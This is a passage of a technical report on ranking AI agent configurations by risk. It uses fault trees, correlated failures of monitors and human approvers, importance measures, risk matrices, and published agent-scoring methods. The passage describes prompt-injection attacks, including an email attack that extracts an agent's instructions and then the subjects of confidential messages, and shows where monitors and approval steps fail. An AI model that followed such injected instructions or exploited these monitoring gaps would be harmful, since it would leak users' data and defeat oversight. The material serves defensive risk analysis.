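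The rules missed 13.4 percent on their own and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent, but together they missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Yang also converts joint miss rates into effective layers, the number of independent safeguards that would have produced the same rate. Two judges counted as between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge counted as about two. Using judges from different companies helped little. Even four judges counted as only 1.65 layers when Yang treated referrals to a human as misses.

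A safeguard's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it would add to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but a group of three judges would have caught every additional action the new rules blocked. An operator choosing a second monitor should therefore test each candidate on the harmful calls that the first monitor missed, which also gives the conditional probability needed for the event tree.

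Pattern-matching rules recognise only what someone wrote a rule for. They missed 52.9 percent of a set of cloud and infrastructure cases they weren't designed to cover. Yang also tested the safeguards on risky command-line scripts from another research team. Every safeguard missed most of the scripts, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Nobody in the study adapted their actions to get past the safeguards. The results support mixing different kinds of safeguard, but they don't justify treating a rule and a judge as independent against an attacker who can study both.

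Some of the overlap between judges probably comes from actions that are hard for anyone to recognise. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 percent of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how it is measured. Other research suggests that language models also make similar errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 percent. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

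An analyst can't use these percentages as beta factors. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while a monitor that can only allow or block a call has only one way to miss a harmful one. The percentages are still evidence against assuming that a second model from another company will fail independently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend using a measure that corrects for how often accurate models would agree by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that the models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy increased.

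The same research suggests that a monitor may miss more of an agent's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a version of the questions with known answers. An operator who tests such a monitor on another model's mistakes may therefore get a miss rate that is too low. Similarity should matter less for injected instructions, since an outsider writes those, but an instruction that fools the agent may well fool a similar monitor too.

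Both of these studies used models that are now old, but the evidence from newer ones is no more reassuring. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This suggests that a majority vote is a poor way to combine monitors. An operator could instead block a call whenever any monitor flags it, which would catch more harmful calls but also stop more legitimate ones. Yang's joint miss rates already assume this stricter rule, so the misses remain dependent even under it.

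Different models can also fail together, because diversity doesn't help when every participant relies on the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted search index (*The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, 2026). In configuration B, an attacker who changed an entry in the company's address book could make an outside address appear under a colleague's name to both the monitor and the approver. Showing one safeguard another's verdict is also risky. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating independently. A second monitor that reads the first one's approval before deciding might add very little protection.

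### Approval fatigue

A person at an approval step shares neither training data nor architecture with the monitor, but their failures on separate calls are still dependent. These failures share a cause, the number of calls the person has already had to approve. People get tired or bored, and each request makes them a little less likely to read the next one properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

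Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.99 percent of them. Measuring how often users miss dangerous requests requires inserting requests that are known to be dangerous.

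Anthropic measured how often users reject a dangerous command at a permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a monitor that approves or blocks tool calls without asking the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

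Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers weren't risking their own code, so people may do better in real work. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap, particularly since the testers knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

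The experiment also shows why the branches of an event tree need conditional rates. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent, compared with nearly 15 percent of the commands it blocked. Testers seem to have had the most trouble with the same commands as the classifier, although six is a small number. If the approver in B missed 95 percent of the harmful emails that got past the monitor, instead of 30 percent, B's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks would rise from 0.36 to 1.14, close to the 1.2 expected for A, which has no approval step.

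Emails may be easier to judge than commands, but the approver in B would have a very repetitive job. If the assistant sends one email per task, only about 1.2 harmful emails get past the monitor in 100,000 tasks, and the approver has to find them among nearly 100,000 ordinary ones. The 0.3 failure rate for the database agent's confirmation step also looks optimistic. Replacing it with the testers' 0.864 would nearly triple both outages and permanent losses, but wouldn't affect the version whose credential can't delete anything.

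Some users turn off the approval step. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users have used this mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. An analyst who relies on the product's documentation may therefore count approval as a safeguard in sessions where it is switched off and its failure rate is 1.

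Reviewers tire as requests increase, so adding an approval step for one tool can weaken the approval step for another. In configuration D, a person approves outgoing mail but not shell commands. If the same person also had to approve shell commands, which are often numerous, they would probably miss a larger share of harmful emails. Assuming they missed the same share of harmful emails and harmful shell commands, the added step would reduce D's total risk at the illustrative rates only if that share stayed below about 62 percent. At the testers' rate, it would raise D's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks from 1.36 to about 1.9.

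Asking people less often may work better. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are presumably about the plan's quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people are reading the plans. Anthropic's classifier also returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people see fewer requests and have more reason to be suspicious of them. The testers' miss rate wouldn't apply to an approval step like that, so an operator would have to measure the step's own miss rate to include it in an event tree.

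## Turning the trees into a ranking of configurations

A company has to choose a quantity to rank configurations by, and different quantities can produce different orders. The fault tree gives the loss frequency, such as 1.2 expected leaks in 100,000 tasks for A. The company could instead use the expected loss, which weights each leak by its cost, or the probability of exceeding a loss limit, such as the chance of a leak that costs more than $500,000. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI risk that produce both kinds of figure. The company could also use the risk per completed task, which is the number of leaks divided by the number of tasks the agent finishes.

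A and D show how these quantities can rank configurations differently. Suppose, again for illustration, that a leak by mail always costs $100,000. A leak through the shell usually costs $20,000, but one in 20 exposes a whole folder and costs $1 million. A completes 75 percent of its tasks, and D completes 90 percent because it can use the shell.

| Quantity | A | D | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected leaks in 100,000 tasks | 1.2 | 1.36 | A |
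| Expected loss in 100,000 tasks | $120,000 | $105,000 | D |
| Chance of a leak costing over $500,000 in 100,000 tasks | 0 | 5 percent | A |
| Expected leaks per 100,000 completed tasks | 1.6 | 1.5 | D |

A company that could absorb several small leaks but not one large one should choose A based on the loss limit. Expected loss makes more sense for a company that could survive either. Risk per completed task is useful if somebody has to do the work anyway, since a task the agent abandons may go to an employee who could also mail the wrong file. However, this figure can fall while the number of leaks rises, and an operator could lower it by giving the agent many trivial tasks. The office assistant's top event does not distinguish leaks by severity, so loss frequency is enough to compare its configurations.

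### Importance measures

A company that knows a configuration's total risk will usually also want to know what to change. Importance measures help by showing how strongly the top event depends on each event below it. Let $P$ be the probability of the top event at the normal rates, $P_0$ its probability if a particular event could never happen, and $P_1$ its probability if that event were certain. The three measures used here are

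$$\text{Birnbaum} = P_1 - P_0 \qquad \text{Fussell-Vesely} = \frac{P - P_0}{P} \qquad \text{Risk reduction worth} = \frac{P}{P_0}$$

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the risk would fall if the event became impossible. For the shell in C, $P$ is 0.000022 and $P_0$ is 0.000012, which is A's total. The shell therefore accounts for 45 percent of C's risk, and removing it would divide the risk by 1.83.

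Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the top event's probability changes as the event's own probability changes. Weglian also describes it as a slope, but his tutorial prints the formula as the ratio $P_1/P_0$. The difference, $P_1 - P_0$, matches that description. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the difference, as does Rausand in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability.

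| Event in C | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious instruction arrives | 0.02 | 91% | 11 |
| The agent mails a document outside by mistake | 0.2 | 9% | 1.1 |
| The monitor misses a harmful email | 0.00006 | 55% | 2.2 |
| The monitor misses a harmful shell command | 0.00002 | 45% | 1.83 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because each cut set contains several events. The mistaken email has the highest Birnbaum importance and the lowest Fussell-Vesely importance. Mistakes would cause many leaks if they were common, but they are rare, and Birnbaum importance does not depend on how likely the event is. Birnbaum importance is more useful for comparing the two monitor rates. Cutting the miss rate by ten percentage points would prevent 0.6 leaks in 100,000 tasks for email and 0.2 for shell commands.

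Risk reduction worth assumes a perfect fix. That is realistic for removing the shell, which eliminates its cut set, but not for improving a monitor, because no monitor will catch every harmful command. For imperfect fixes, Rausand suggests calculating a credible improvement potential, using the best reliability the component could actually reach. If the company could halve the shell monitor's miss rate to 0.25, C's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks would fall from 2.2 to 1.7, which divides the risk by only 1.29.

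A tool's importance also depends on the rest of the configuration. The shell has the same rates in C and D, but in D it accounts for 74 percent of the risk and has a risk reduction worth of 3.8, because D's approval step makes the mail route safer. A fixed importance score for shell access would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two configurations.

Importance measures consider one change at a time, so it can be a mistake to work down a list of the most valuable changes. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that choosing from the top of a priority list can conflict with choosing the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Overlapping safeguards cause a similar problem. Suppose the company has to keep the shell in C and can afford two of three improvements:

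- A second mail monitor, whose misses are independent of the first one's, would prevent 0.96 leaks in 100,000 tasks.
- An approval step for mail would prevent 0.84.
- Halving the shell monitor's miss rate would prevent 0.5.

The two changes that help most individually both protect the mail route, and together they would leave 1.07 expected leaks. Combining the second mail monitor with the better shell monitor would leave 0.74.

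Rausand also warns that defining Birnbaum's measure as a slope requires independent components. In B, a better monitor may leave the approver with emails that are harder to judge, so the slope would overstate B's improvement.

Despite these limits, importance measures are a good way to decide which rates to test further. Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates, then looking for better data on the components with the highest importance. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that relative importances also tend to be less uncertain than absolute probabilities. In many past analyses, they found that fewer than 20 percent of the basic events contributed more than 90 percent of the top event's probability. They also found that importances usually fell into groups that differed by orders of magnitude, so the ranking rarely depended on precise data. The office assistant's importances are much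 closer together, since C's mail and shell routes cause 1.2 and 1.0 expected leaks.

### An order that holds at any failure rates

Most of the ranking can be done without failure rates. If every scenario that causes the loss in one configuration also causes it in another, the first can't be riskier than the second, provided the events have the same joint probabilities in both.

To prove this, let $\omega$ be a complete outcome for one task, which settles whether each basic event happens. One outcome might be that a malicious instruction arrives, the agent follows it by mail, the monitor misses the email, and an approver would stop it if there were one. Let $p(\omega)$ be the outcome's probability, and let $\phi_X(\omega)$ be 1 if configuration $X$ leaks a document in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The risk of $X$ is the total probability of the outcomes in which it leaks:

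$$P_X = \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,\phi_X(\omega)$$

If $Y$ leaks in every outcome in which $X$ leaks, then $\phi_Y(\omega) - \phi_X(\omega)$ is never negative, so

$$P_Y - P_X = \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,\big(\phi_Y(\omega) - \phi_X(\omega)\big) \geq 0$$

The proof doesn't break $p(\omega)$ down into separate failure rates, so it holds for any rates and any dependence between the events. If the approver in B missed exactly the emails that the monitor missed, B would be as risky as A, but it couldn't be riskier. Rausand notes a special case of this result, that risk reduction worth is at least 1 in every coherent system.

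An analyst can apply the result by comparing minimal cut sets. $X$ is no riskier than $Y$ if every cut set of $X$ contains a cut set of $Y$. B's cut sets are A's with the approval failure added, and C has all of A's cut sets plus one for the shell. E has no cut sets. The order from safest to riskiest is therefore E, B, A, C. D has all of B's cut sets and one more, and each of D's cut sets contains one of C's, so D lies between B and C.

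This settles nine of the ten possible pairs, all but A and D. A document leaks under D but not under A if the agent follows a malicious instruction through the shell and the monitor misses the command. A document leaks under A but not under D if the agent follows the instruction by email, the monitor misses the email, and a person would have caught it. We need the rates to tell which case happens more often.

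The same argument works for expected loss and for the probability of exceeding a loss limit, as long as no outcome has a larger loss in $X$ than in $Y$. It fails for risk per completed task, where C would look safer than A if the shell let C complete more than 1.83 times as many tasks as A.

E's first place is less certain than the rest of the order, because a fallible address check would give E a cut set that doesn't contain any of B's. If the company kept the monitor in E, every leak by mail would require the monitor to miss the email, as in A, so E would be no riskier than A however often the address check failed.

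The result also covers only the scenarios in the tree. For example, an approval step lets another person see outgoing documents, and that person might leak one, which can't happen in A. This is less of a concern for the shell, because C can do everything A can and more.

The condition about joint probabilities is the result's main weakness, because changing the permissions or safeguards may also change how people and agents behave. Suppose the company adds an approver to A and then loosens the monitor to reduce false alarms, expecting the approver to catch whatever it misses. If the monitor's miss rate for harmful emails rose above 0.67, B would be riskier than A, even though a leak in B would still require one more failure than a leak in A. Attackers might also target agents with more powerful tools, and an agent that can't use one route might try another. In all these cases the two configurations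 have different probabilities $p(\omega)$, and we can no longer tell which is riskier by comparing their cut sets.

When the condition does hold, the trees sometimes give the size of a difference as well as its direction. In the notation of the fault tree, where $a$ is the approver's miss rate,

$$\frac{P_B}{P_A} = \frac{(if + k)\,u\,a}{(if + k)\,u} = a = 0.3$$

B's risk is 0.3 times A's at any attack rate, because the rate multiplies both risks and cancels out of the ratio. If malicious instructions were a hundred times as common, the expected leaks in 100,000 tasks would rise to about 100 in A and 30 in B. The company can therefore know that approval would prevent 70 percent of leaks without knowing how many leaks to expect. Jackson and colleagues likewise observe that risk models may produce the same ranking but different estimates of the size of the damage.

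The ratio does depend on the approver's miss rate for emails that got past the monitor, which could be much higher than 0.3. If the approver isn't equally good at catching attacks and honest mistakes, the ratio would instead lie between the two miss rates, and the attack rate would affect it again.

### The break-even point between A and D

A and D have equal risk when the mail leaks that D's approver prevents are exactly as frequent as the leaks that its shell adds. With $v$ for the shell monitor's miss rate and the other rates unchanged,

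$$0.000012 \times 0.7 = 0.001 \times 0.02 \times v$$

which gives $v = 0.42$. The example's value is 0.5, so D is riskier, but a moderately better monitor would reverse the order. If the company knew only that $v$ was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, with every value equally likely, the chance that D was actually safer would be 0.22/0.6, or 37 percent. The range is as hypothetical as the rates, and a real one would have to come from tests, incidents or expert judgement.

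That calculation varies the monitor's miss rate for shell commands but keeps its miss rate for email at 0.2. This may be unrealistic if the same monitor inspects both, because a monitor that is worse than expected at one task may well be worse at the other. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend varying rates together when they are based on the same data. If the two miss rates always rose and fell in proportion, D would always be 13 percent riskier than A, and their order would never flip. The 37 percent therefore depends as much on how the two rates are assumed to be related as on the range.

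The attack rate also affects whether A or D is safer, although it had no effect on the ratio between A and B. D would be safer than A if malicious instructions arrived in fewer than about one in 2,100 tasks, because honest mistakes would then make up more of the risk. In this example, honest mistakes never use the shell, and D's approver stops 70 percent of those that get past the monitor.

### How risk matrices can reverse an order

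Many organisations rank risks without estimating rates. They use a risk matrix, a table that combines a frequency category and a severity category into a priority such as low, medium or high. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying on such methods, though it acknowledges the usual argument that they are simpler, more transparent and need less data.

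The best-known critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, and they can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Such a reversal could easily happen with the office assistant. Suppose the company uses A for routine files, which cost $10,000 each if they leak, and B for contracts, which cost $90,000 each. Its matrix treats more than one expected leak in 100,000 tasks as high frequency and a cost above $100,000 as high severity. A has high frequency and low severity, so the matrix rates it medium. B is low on both, so it gets a low rating. But the expected loss in 100,000 tasks is $12,000 for A and $32,400 for B, so the matrix would lead the company to worry more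 about the smaller risk.

Redrawing the boundaries can't remove this problem entirely, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. If risk is frequency times severity, the points with equal risk form a downward-sloping curve, because a higher frequency offsets a lower severity. The matrix's cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Near an edge between two ratings, some points on the higher-rated side have less risk than some points on the lower-rated side.

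Cox therefore looked for colourings in which every risk rated red at least exceeds every risk rated green. He also ruled out jumps from green to red without an intermediate rating, and required red and green cells to be consistent with other cells that contain the same levels of risk. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix satisfies all these conditions. Its leftmost column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. Every risk in the lowest frequency category therefore gets the lowest rating, which is a problem for agents with powerful tools because their worst losses may be rare and very severe.

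Risk matrices perform worst when severe losses are rare and minor ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, a two-by-two matrix for hazards whose frequency equals a constant minus their severity. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and the constant is 0.75, every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125 and every hazard rated medium has a lower risk. A company that dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one that chose at random. Agent permissions probably produce a similar pattern, because a sensible operator puts the strictest safeguards on the most damaging actions, making those actions rarer.

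Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the infections in roughly the right order, and every medium-rated infection posed more risk than every low-rated one. A reversal appeared only when they added invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data. However, the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. They conclude that organisations should keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than make them. That seems fair for an organisation comparing unrelated hazards with little data, though the evidence comes from a single set of diseases, and none of the real ones rated above medium.

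Adding numbers to the categories doesn't necessarily help. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary of a review of 30 papers that use risk matrices, the resulting ranking is arbitrary because it can reverse depending on whether the scores ascend or descend. For example, suppose an analyst scores frequency and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies them. A hazard scored 5 and 1 gets 5, and one scored 3 and 2 gets 6, so the second ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score instead, the same hazards get 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 12. Lower products are now worse, so the order reverses even though the hazards haven't changed.

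A company that has already built a fault tree has little reason to convert its results into a matrix. If the boundary between frequency categories were one leak in 100,000 tasks, the matrix would put A, C and D in the same category. For a company with no rates, comparing the cut sets is a better place to start, since for the office assistant it leaves only the order of A and D undecided.

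## Published methods for scoring agents and their tools

An operator who doesn't want to build a fault tree from scratch can choose from several published methods. Most of them score attack paths or individual tools, compare whole products, or judge one action at a time, rather than scoring a configuration. Developers tested the agent-specific methods on example applications and benchmarks, but not against losses that real operators had suffered.

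### Attack graphs for applications with several agents

An attack graph shows the steps by which an attacker could reach a goal. It resembles a fault tree, because each step requires all of its conditions and several steps may lead to the same goal. The main practical difference is that a program generates the attack graph from a description of the system. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a widely used generator, to applications in which several agents pass work to one another.

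The analyst describes the application as a list of facts, such as which agent receives the user's request, which agents exchange data, which can reach the internet or a mail server, and which language model each one runs on. Information about the models' weaknesses comes from a database that the team started, which has 44 records on 37 model versions. Each record describes an attack and gives its success rate if the source reported one. MulVAL then applies rules to the facts. Under one rule, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, runs on a model with a suitable weakness, and has no input sanitisation. Other rules determine which agents the attack can reach next.

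ATAG scores both agents and attack paths. An agent's score is the number of its interactions multiplied by the success rate of attacks on its model. To score a path, ATAG multiplies the scores of the conditions that each step requires. If several rules lead to the same goal, it uses the highest-scoring one. The analyst can then sort the paths by score to find the riskiest.

Neither score is a probability. An agent with five interactions and a 64 percent attack success rate would score 3.2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A path score can stay below 1, but it leaves out how often attackers try, so at best it estimates the chance that an attack succeeds once it has started. For that estimate to hold, each success rate must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, but the rates in the database come from separate experiments. Every agent in the two applications that Gandhi and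 colleagues tested runs on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents' failures are unlikely to be independent.

Using only the highest-scoring rule also understates risk. In configuration C of the office assistant, attacks by mail and attacks by shell each cause a leak in one of every 100,000 tasks. Counting only one of them gives C the same score as A, which has only the mail route, even though C's risk from attacks is twice as large.

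ATAG also treats a guardrail as either present or missing. Adding input sanitisation stops the prompt injection rule from applying and removes every path that depends on it. The equivalent in a fault tree would be to model the monitor as a house event, so a monitor that misses a fifth of harmful emails would count as perfect.

The first case study is a trip planner with three agents. The attacker adds a line to the travel request recommending a particular blog, and hidden text on the blog makes the agents send the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The second is an email responder, which is much closer to the office assistant. The attacker first sends an email that gets one agent to reveal its instructions in the automatic reply. A second email, disguised as an urgent work request, asks for a list of recent messages with "Sensitive" or "Confidential" in the subject. The application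 searches the mailbox and sends the attacker each message's subject, sender and first 50 characters.

ATAG produced graphs of both attacks, which Gandhi and colleagues take as evidence that it models real threats accurately. This is weak evidence, because they wrote the rules to describe these same attacks. They also report no numerical scores for either application, so the case studies test how ATAG draws graphs but not its ranking. One rule looks too narrow. It allows the data leak only if the agent is also vulnerable to leaking its instructions, but an attacker who guessed how the responder worked could presumably skip that step and send the second email. An operator who fixed only the instruction leak would see the data leak vanish from the graph too, even though it might still be possible.

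ATAG is built to rank agents and attack paths, but an operator could also use it to compare permissions by changing the facts and regenerating the graph. For example, the rule for the data leak requires a connection to the mail server, so removing that connection removes the leak. An analyst could quickly find the routes that a permission opens this way, even if they ignored the scores and took the rates from elsewhere.

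### Counting the dangerous tools an agent can see

A simpler approach is to count the dangerous tools. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, argue that an agent asked to summarise an email shouldn't see a tool for sending or deleting one. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, decides at each step which tools to show the agent. It relies on the application to refuse calls to hidden tools.

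Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. Reading and searching are low risk. Reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium risk. Actions that can't be reversed, are visible to outsiders or transfer value are high risk. A tool on the border between two levels gets the higher one. Medium- and high-risk tools also need authorisation, which means a trusted step must first establish a required fact. For instance, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

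The method then looks for the path to the user's goal with the lowest score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j c_j + \lambda \sum_j r_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of using tool $j$, set to 1 in the experiments, and $r_j$ is 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high risk. The operator chooses $\lambda$ to reflect how much risk matters. Suppose the agent could reach its goal with one high-risk call or four low-risk ones. The safe path scores 4 whatever $\lambda$ is. The risky path scores 3 if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 5 if $\lambda$ is 1, so the method selects the safe path only at the larger value. The method then shows the next tool on the selected path, unless that tool still lacks authorisation.

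Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. They used a simple program in place of a language model, and it followed any injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible. With every tool visible, all the injections succeeded. With a filter that showed only the tools needed for the next step, regardless of their risk, 25 percent of injections succeeded. Causal gating stopped every injection and still completed every task when $\lambda$ was 2. At 0.5, it also stopped every injection, but half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed because the method never showed a tool they required.

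The experiment confirms that a program can't call a tool that the application withholds, but it doesn't estimate how much safer a real agent would be. The 25 percent figure comes from the benchmark's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks used for the attacks contained a dangerous shortcut. Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison with seven hosted language models, and all seven gave the same result, 25 percent without the gate and none with it. They interpret this as support for the method. But they forced the models to pick a tool wherever the hosting service allowed it, and the filter showed very few tools at a time, so the models may have had little chance to refuse.

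The protection also depends on who can establish authorisation. When injected text could forge it, the attack success rate with the gate rose from zero to 25 percent. In the benchmark, reading an email can also be enough to confirm the recipient of a reply. The confirmation must come from verified data rather than the email's text, but an attacker who writes from a real address would pass that check. The attack on the email responder sent the data out in this kind of reply.

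Iyer and Babu acknowledge that gating does not prevent the misuse of a tool once it has been authorised. This limits its benefit for the office assistant, whose job includes sending mail. If half of its tasks needed no outgoing mail, and malicious instructions were equally common in both halves, hiding the mail tool when it wasn't needed would reduce A's expected leaks from attacks from 1.0 to 0.5 per 100,000 tasks. That improvement would be worthwhile, but smaller than the benchmark suggests.

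The same paper proposes a weighted attack surface, which adds up the risk values of all the tools visible to an agent. Suppose the office assistant's tools are always visible and its mail tool and shell both count as high risk. Mail in E would probably count as high risk too, since a sent email is hard to take back. The table compares this score with the fault tree's results and with the riskiest single attack path, calculated from the example's illustrative rates.

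| Configuration | Expected leaks in 100,000 tasks | Leaks from the riskiest attack path | Weighted attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.3 | 4 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.0 | 8 |
| D | 1.36 | 1.0 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Scoring by the riskiest path alone gives A, C and D the same score because it leaves out every other path. The weighted attack surface is the same for A, B and E because it counts tools regardless of who can receive the mail or whether a person approves it. An operator who relied on the weighted attack surface would see no benefit in restricting mail to in-house addresses, the most effective change in the example.

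Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Disagreements show which assumptions matter most, while agreement should increase confidence in the result. The three scores in the table never rank two configurations in opposite orders, although they often tie. This agreement shouldn't count for much, because adding a tool can never lower any of the scores, so they were always likely to rank the configurations with a shell as the least safe.

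### Measuring whole products under attack

Another approach is to attack complete products and count how often they misbehave. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 combinations of four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A harness is the program around the model that manages its tools, permissions and memory.

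The researchers created 328 attacks from 76 ordinary office tasks. In each attack, the attacker placed a fixed malicious text in a single location, such as an uploaded file, a web page, a skill or the agent's memory. The researchers decided in advance what would count as unsafe behaviour, and a program checked the records afterwards for signs of it. They ran every attack once on each combination, for a total of 6,560 runs.

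The agents behaved unsafely in 68.0 percent of all runs, but in some runs they may never have encountered the malicious text. Excluding safe runs that had inconclusive records or showed no evidence of contact or deliberate defence raises the rate to 75.8 percent. This second rate is closer to the probability used in a fault tree for the event "the agent follows a malicious instruction", because that event assumes the agent has received one.

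By the second measure, the combinations ranged from 58.0 to 93.7 percent. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate of the five models in all four harnesses, but the safest harness was OpenClaw for three of the models and Hermes for the other two. A company that chose its model and harness from separate rankings could therefore miss the safest combination.

Task success was a poor guide to safety. In 97.4 percent of the unsafe runs, the agent still produced the document or other result the user had asked for. Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the combination with the highest completion rate, behaved unsafely in about 90 percent of the runs it completed.

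The location of the malicious text also made a large difference. When attackers disguised an instruction as part of ordinary content, the agents behaved unsafely 98.7 percent of the time if it was in a skill, but 46.5 percent if it came from an outside tool service. These attacks also differed in other ways, so Zhou and colleagues compared a smaller set with the same task, technique and intended harm. The gap between the most and least dangerous locations still averaged about 41 percentage points. An operator should therefore look at the results for the locations its agent reads, because a product's overall rate could be misleading for an assistant that handles mail and documents but never installs skills.

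Zhou and colleagues rank products rather than permission sets. Each harness had its own way of handling permissions, but the researchers didn't vary the permissions within a harness, so the results can't show how much safer a product would be without shell access. A program handled the permission prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure what a human approver would have caught. Because each attack ran only once per combination, small differences between products may be due to chance. The published uncertainty ranges reflect the choice of tasks but not variation between repeated runs.

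The unsafe rates aren't loss rates either, because they include prohibited attempts that cause no damage. If 0.758 replaced the illustrative 0.05 for following an instruction sent by mail, A's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks would rise from 1.2 to about 15. That would be too high if the company's real attackers knew less about each task than the researchers did. The ratio between A and B would stay the same, as it does when the attack rate changes.

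### A risk budget for a single workflow

Rates of unsafe behaviour give a minor mishap the same weight as a disaster. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to prevent rare but severe outcomes by giving each workflow a limited risk budget. Every step uses up some of the budget, so an agent that has already taken several risky steps has less freedom later. If the budget is 20 and each step uses 8, the first two steps can go ahead but the third can't, even though a separate limit of 10 per step would allow all three. The budget could help stop chains of calls that look acceptable one at a time.

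The cost of a step comes from two sources. Rules look for signs such as personal data, secrets or an outside recipient, and a language model judges the step in the context of the workflow. Before a step runs, the method generates several possible versions of the agent's output and scores each one. It then calculates a weighted average of the worst scores:

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{k=\lceil \alpha K \rceil}^{K} w_k\, c_{(k)}$$

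Here $K$ is the number of samples, $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$th lowest cost, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the distribution to ignore. The weights $w_k$ sum to 1 and are larger for higher costs. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the method rejects the action and prompts the agent for another. After several failures, it ends the workflow with a safe reply.

Suppose nine of ten samples cost 1, the other costs 30, and the remaining budget is 10. The ordinary average is 3.9, which would allow the step. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the method counts only the two highest costs, 1 and 30, and weights them 0.4 and 0.6. The result is 18.4, which is over budget, so the method rejects the step.

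The number of samples limits how rare an outcome the method can detect. Ten samples have a 90 percent chance of missing an outcome that occurs 1 percent of the time. At the $\alpha$ that Pan and colleagues recommend, about 0.95, the formula uses only the worst sample when there are fewer than 20. The honest mistake in the office assistant example occurs once in 100,000 tasks, so a handful of samples would almost never reveal it. The method is probably better at catching actions that are usually harmful than rare accidents.

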